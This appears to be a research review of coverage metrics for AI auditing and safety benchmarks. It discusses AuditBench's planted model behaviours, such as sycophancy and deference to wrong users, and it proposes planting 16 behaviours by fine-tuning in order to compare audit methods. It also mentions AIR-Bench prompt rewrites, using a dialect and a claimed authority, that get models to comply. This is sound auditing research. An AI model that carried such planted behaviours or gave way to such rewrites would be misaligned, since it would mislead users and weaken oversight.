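Each success rate estimates recall over a flat list of 14 behaviours with no broader groups above them, so it corresponds to the last point of a coverage curve. A guess earns either full credit or none. One planted behaviour makes the model increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. Some investigators read summaries describing this rising enthusiasm but mistook it for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In a tree of behaviours, this wrong guess would be nearer to the correct answer than a guess about Russia.

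Success rates for separate behaviours are more useful than the overall average. If an auditor runs one investigation for each behaviour b in a cluster, and each succeeds with probability p(b), the chance of covering the cluster is

1 − product of (1 − p(b)) over the behaviours in the cluster

Averaging this over all the clusters at a cut gives the expected coverage fraction. Two behaviours from AuditBench show how it can change a comparison:

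| Behaviour | Chat only | With Petri transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholds information that could harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Average success | 60.2% | 60.9% |
| Chance of finding at least one | 95.4% | 84.8% |

The last two rows are our calculation. If a tree placed both behaviours in one cluster, Petri would lead very slightly at the leaves, but chat alone would lead by more than ten points one level up. Chat alone almost always finds the second behaviour, and one finding is enough to cover the cluster. When two methods have the same average success within a cluster of two behaviours, the method with the more uneven success is more likely to cover the cluster.

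These two behaviours make an artificial cluster, so the reversal is weak evidence of how the tools would compare on a sensible hierarchy. But Sheshadri and colleagues publish the results for every model and tool, so anyone who groups the 14 behaviours into a hierarchy could compute a short coverage curve for each tool without running another investigation.

The list of planted behaviours also leaves out any odd habits Llama 3.3 already had. An investigator that correctly reports one of these gets no credit, so the success rate measures only recall of the planted behaviours.

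### Broad descriptions and EvalTree's recall

In AuditBench, every target is a separate item on a list. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, look for weaknesses at several levels of detail, using a tree of the skills that a benchmark tests. Given a model's result on every question, EvalTree works as follows:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires.
2. K-means splits the questions into groups by the embeddings of these descriptions, then splits each group again. At each split, EvalTree tries between 2 and 10 groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette score.
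3. A language model names each group from the descriptions of its parts.
4. EvalTree reports a group as a weakness if the model's accuracy there is significantly below a chosen threshold, and also below it in every part with enough questions. Otherwise it looks further down the tree.

The fourth step stops EvalTree from reporting "algebra" when the model is weak only at abstract algebra. EvalTree can therefore report weaknesses from different depths of its tree.

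To measure recall, the team needed a model with known weaknesses, so they simulated one. They wrote ten weaknesses at various levels of detail for MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. In one simulation, the model had a 70% chance of solving a question that involved none of these weaknesses. Each weakness that a question involved multiplied this chance by 0.2, so one weakness reduced it to 14%.

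The EvalTree paper compares its method with two others. QualEval sorts questions into 20 skills at a single level, and TextDiff uses a language model to describe how failed questions differ from solved ones. Each method produced a list of ten weaknesses.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

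The team computes recall by finding, for each of the ten true weaknesses, the share of its questions that also fall under some reported weakness, then averaging those shares. Precision reverses this calculation, starting with the questions under each reported weakness and finding the share that involve some true weakness. F1 combines recall and precision.

QualEval, the single-level method, has almost perfect recall because its descriptions are broad. One true weakness was solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its solutions. EvalTree named these formulas in its description of the weakness. QualEval reported "Solving linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations, including factoring and roots", which covers the affected questions and many others. A method that reported only "solving mathematics problems" would have a recall of 1.

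The same inflation occurs when an evaluator marks everything below a broad finding as covered. Precision reveals it here, because questions unrelated to any true weakness lower the score. A coverage curve would also reveal it if evaluators marked nothing below a broad finding as covered. QualEval's curve would then be high at the coarse cuts and fall where its descriptions are no longer specific enough.

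The lists of true and reported weaknesses for this simulation are public, so an evaluator could place them in one tree and draw that curve. But ten weaknesses are too few for much confidence, and the tree should not be EvalTree's own.

### Trees and clusters without a count of findings

Other systems group failures or activity in detail but don't count findings at each level. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test tasks mainly by which models fail them and gives only a small weight to what the tasks are about. From 2,664 tasks and 18 models, Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed and sorted them into 25 clusters. The structure is nearly flat, since only one large cluster is divided further, into two.

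Saban tested whether the clusters help find a new model's weaknesses from a small sample of tasks. For each model in turn, Saban rebuilt the clusters without that model, then compared the estimated ranking of its weaknesses with the true ranking. The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Way of choosing tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
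|---|---|---|---|
| From every cluster | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| In proportion to each benchmark | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| By uncertainty | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Sampling from every cluster does best with 50 tasks but worse than two of the other methods with 500, even though the clusters stay the same. In the image-retrieval study, the ranking changed with the number of clusters. An evaluator may therefore need to vary both the number of tasks and the number of clusters.

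The result for 50 tasks also needs some care, because Saban's method is meant to take at least three tasks from each cluster, which would require 75 tasks for 25 clusters. The 50-task samples can't have met this minimum unless the rebuilt versions had fewer clusters.

In *Coverage Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and Garg (2026) of Scale Labs examined a benchmark for search systems. They divided its nutrition-science documents into 326 clusters and assigned the test queries to them. About 30% of the queries concerned tumour biology, while many large clusters had few queries or none.

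They then wrote new queries for some of the untested clusters. Three search systems scored between 0.80 and 0.87 on cancer cell lines, but between 0.34 and 0.48 on statistical methods. A system may therefore have a serious weakness on an untested cluster, or none. The published account doesn't give the number of untested clusters, so it provides no coverage fraction even for the one level studied. A query could also count towards several clusters.

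*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that sorts the steps of AI agents, such as messages, tool calls and their results, into a full tree of clusters. Each step belongs to one cluster or stays unassigned. A published version of the tree never changes, and the system adds new steps to the existing clusters until someone publishes another version.

These choices suit a coverage curve because they give each step a single place and keep the denominator fixed. Taxi also stores checks that fail when a known fault reappears in an agent's work. A team could mark the clusters in which a check has failed and count them at every level, but Dar reports no such count. In Dar's comparison of ways to sort steps, "coverage" means whether a method can place every step. Dar also warns that agents' behaviour may drift until an old tree no longer fits it.

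### Safety benchmarks and layered risk taxonomies

In a taxonomy written by hand, the number of categories at each level is known, and several studies have mapped benchmarks onto such taxonomies. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang et al., 2024) uses a taxonomy of AI risks drawn from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. It has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories from top to bottom.

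The team checked three safety benchmarks against the level with 45 categories. SALAD-Bench covered 32 of them (71%), HEx-PHI 23 (51%) and HarmBench 12 (27%). They chose this level as a compromise between broad and narrow categories and give no figures for the other levels.

We can use these figures to set limits on coverage at the neighbouring levels. Each covered category must contain at least one covered subcategory, and each missed category at least one missed subcategory, so SALAD-Bench covers between 32 and 301 of the 314 narrowest categories. Similar reasoning gives the limits for the 16 broader categories.

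| Benchmark | 16 categories | 45 categories | 314 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 19–100% | 71% | 10–96% |
| HEx-PHI | 6–100% | 51% | 7–93% |
| HarmBench | 6–75% | 27% | 4–89% |

A reader who knows only that SALAD-Bench covers 71% of the categories can't tell whether it tests a tenth of the specific risks or nearly all of them. The ranges also overlap so much that the three benchmarks could rank differently at the level above or below.

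Even combined, the three benchmarks cover at most 37 of the 45 categories (82%). At least eight categories, including automated decision-making and non-consensual nudity, are missing from all three.

The narrowest level can matter in practice. When the team tested 22 models on the team's own benchmark, the models refused requests for hate speech more consistently than requests in any other category. But many models often complied when the hate speech was based on genetic information, gender or occupation.

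*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) gives counts at all three of its levels, but they show how much of the taxonomy is public rather than how much a method found. The full taxonomy has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories, of which the public version shows 8, 17 and 32. By our calculation, the coverage curve is 80%, 81% and 46%. Someone who checked only the upper two levels would think that about four fifths of the taxonomy was public, but more than half of the subcategories are missing from the public version.

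The taxonomy also has a practical rule for choosing its leaves. Its makers split a risk in two if testing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if people would always test them together. A similar rule could make the finest level of a behaviour hierarchy less arbitrary.

Other reviews examine coverage at only one level. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates the coverage of ten risk categories in words such as "moderate" and "high". *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) records whether each benchmark states which risks it leaves out, which would help anyone compiling a list of missed clusters.

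### Agent benchmarks and the tree of occupations

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to a full coverage curve. It maps 43 AI agent benchmarks onto two trees from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. The first tree has 23 job families, with 743 occupations and 5,806 tasks that involve computers. The second sorts skills into 4 groups, then 9, then 41.

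A language model matched benchmark examples to paths through each tree, from a broad category down to a narrow one. Two people checked 90 examples, and agreement was about 90% for both trees. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the first tree and 85.4% of the second.

The team defines coverage as the share of a tree's paths that the examples reach, but the published percentages seem to be calculated from counts at particular levels. Every figure for the first tree is a multiple of 1/23, so 56.5% is probably 13 of the 23 job families. Most of the skill figures are multiples of 1/41, and 85.4% corresponds to 35 of the 41 skills.

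However, three skill percentages are consistent with a denominator of 9 instead. A travel-planning benchmark has 44.4%, or 4 of 9, and appears just above WebArena, a web-task benchmark, which has 43.9%, or 18 of 41. If this reading is right, the table compares broad groups with narrow skills, and the order of these two benchmarks is not meaningful. Stating the number of clusters beside each percentage would prevent this confusion.

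Many of the benchmarks also add little to one another's coverage. GDPval alone reaches 11 job families and 24 skills. All 43 benchmarks together reach 13 families and 35 skills, so the other 42 add two families and 11 skills.

Wang and colleagues could extend the first curve to occupations and tasks, because they matched examples to full paths. They could also weight the curve by employment, since they have figures for each branch. Most of their examples concern computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US jobs. Management accounts for only 1.4% of examples, although 88% of its work is digital.

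The team would first need to take larger samples. To save money, it drew examples from large benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when coverage was barely rising. Coverage of 23 families levels off much sooner than coverage of 5,806 tasks, so the existing samples would understate coverage at the fine end of the curve.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) starts from a related classification, which divides occupations into 23, 98, 459 and 867 groups at successively finer levels. It keeps 117 of the 867 narrowest groups, or about 13%. The digits of an occupation's code show which broader groups it belongs to, so anyone with the list of 117 codes could calculate coverage at the other three levels.

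Loose matching can also produce a high coverage figure. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports coverage of 287 occupations and 71.9% of their daily tasks. The researchers identified skills that many occupations share and tested agents on representative tasks for each skill. The 71.9% therefore includes tasks that no agent attempted but that share a skill with a tested task.

### A small experiment that would produce a curve

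An evaluator could draw a first curve from AIR-Bench without running any model, because Zeng, Yang and colleagues have published the prompts, responses and grades. They rewrote their basic prompts in two ways, once in an uncommon dialect and once with a claim that an authority supports the request. The evaluator could treat these as two methods of getting a model to comply, each with about the same number of prompts. For each method, the evaluator would mark every narrow category in which the method succeeded at least once, then count the marked categories at all four levels.

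This would compare two methods on one tree, but the denominator would include risks to which the model never gives way. For a denominator of behaviours that the model does show, researchers could adapt AuditBench as follows:

1. Write 16 behaviours that form a balanced tree with 2, 4, 8 and 16 clusters. One pair might be praising weak poems and praising weak essays. Ask people who haven't seen the tree to sort the descriptions, and rewrite any pair that they separate.
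2. Plant all 16 in one model by training on example conversations, and in a second model by training on documents. Check that each behaviour appears in scenarios designed to bring it out.
3. Choose two audit methods and give them equal budgets. The budget should include any extra language model that generates prompts, which AuditBench's limit on the investigator's own writing does not.
4. Let each audit report up to 20 findings. AuditBench's limit of ten guesses would cap leaf coverage at 10 of 16, or 63%.
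5. Have a judge who doesn't know which method produced a finding match it to a leaf, to a broader cluster or to nothing.
6. Run 16 audits for each method on each model, draw a curve for every audit, and average the curves.

This takes 64 audits, compared with 896 for each set of tools in AuditBench. Chat alone and chat with Petri transcripts would be a good first pair, since they succeeded on different behaviours.

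All 16 behaviours should be in the same model because a real auditor has to divide their attention. Finding one kind of flattery may lead the auditor to other kinds or distract them from a fault in the model's code. If each model has only one behaviour, as in AuditBench, neither can happen. The disadvantage is that training might blend similar behaviours, which the checks in step 2 should reveal.

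Sixteen audits should be enough to detect a fairly large difference. In the 16-leaf tree, the coverage of eight random findings has a standard deviation of about 0.09 at the middle cuts. If real audits vary by the same amount, the difference between two 16-audit averages has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.07 would be noticeable. Real audits will probably vary more, because the number of findings will also differ between audits. The evaluator shouldn't pool the 16 lists into one, because the curve would then describe a method with 16 times the budget.

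If one method has higher coverage at every cut in both models, recall alone would have ranked the two methods correctly. If their coverage curves cross by more than the error, the ranking reverses between cuts, which recall alone would not show.

Planted behaviours may not represent natural ones, however. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three interpretability tools that had helped auditors find planted behaviours. They gave an agent a conversation that contained an unexpected natural behaviour and asked whether a given change to the prompt would affect it. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. This is a reason to doubt that a tool's advantage on planted behaviours would carry over to natural ones, although predicting a behaviour is a different task from discovering one.

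Karvonen and colleagues' system, CHIVE, could also supply natural behaviours for a second experiment. It samples 30 replies to each of many thousands of prompts, picks out unexpected behaviours, and tests each with 5 to 15 edited prompts. They estimate that a full investigation costs $1 to $2, so a census of 500 behaviours would cost about $500 to $1,000. Whoever runs the experiment would then have to build the tree by clustering, and the census would still miss any behaviour that CHIVE's screening model overlooked.
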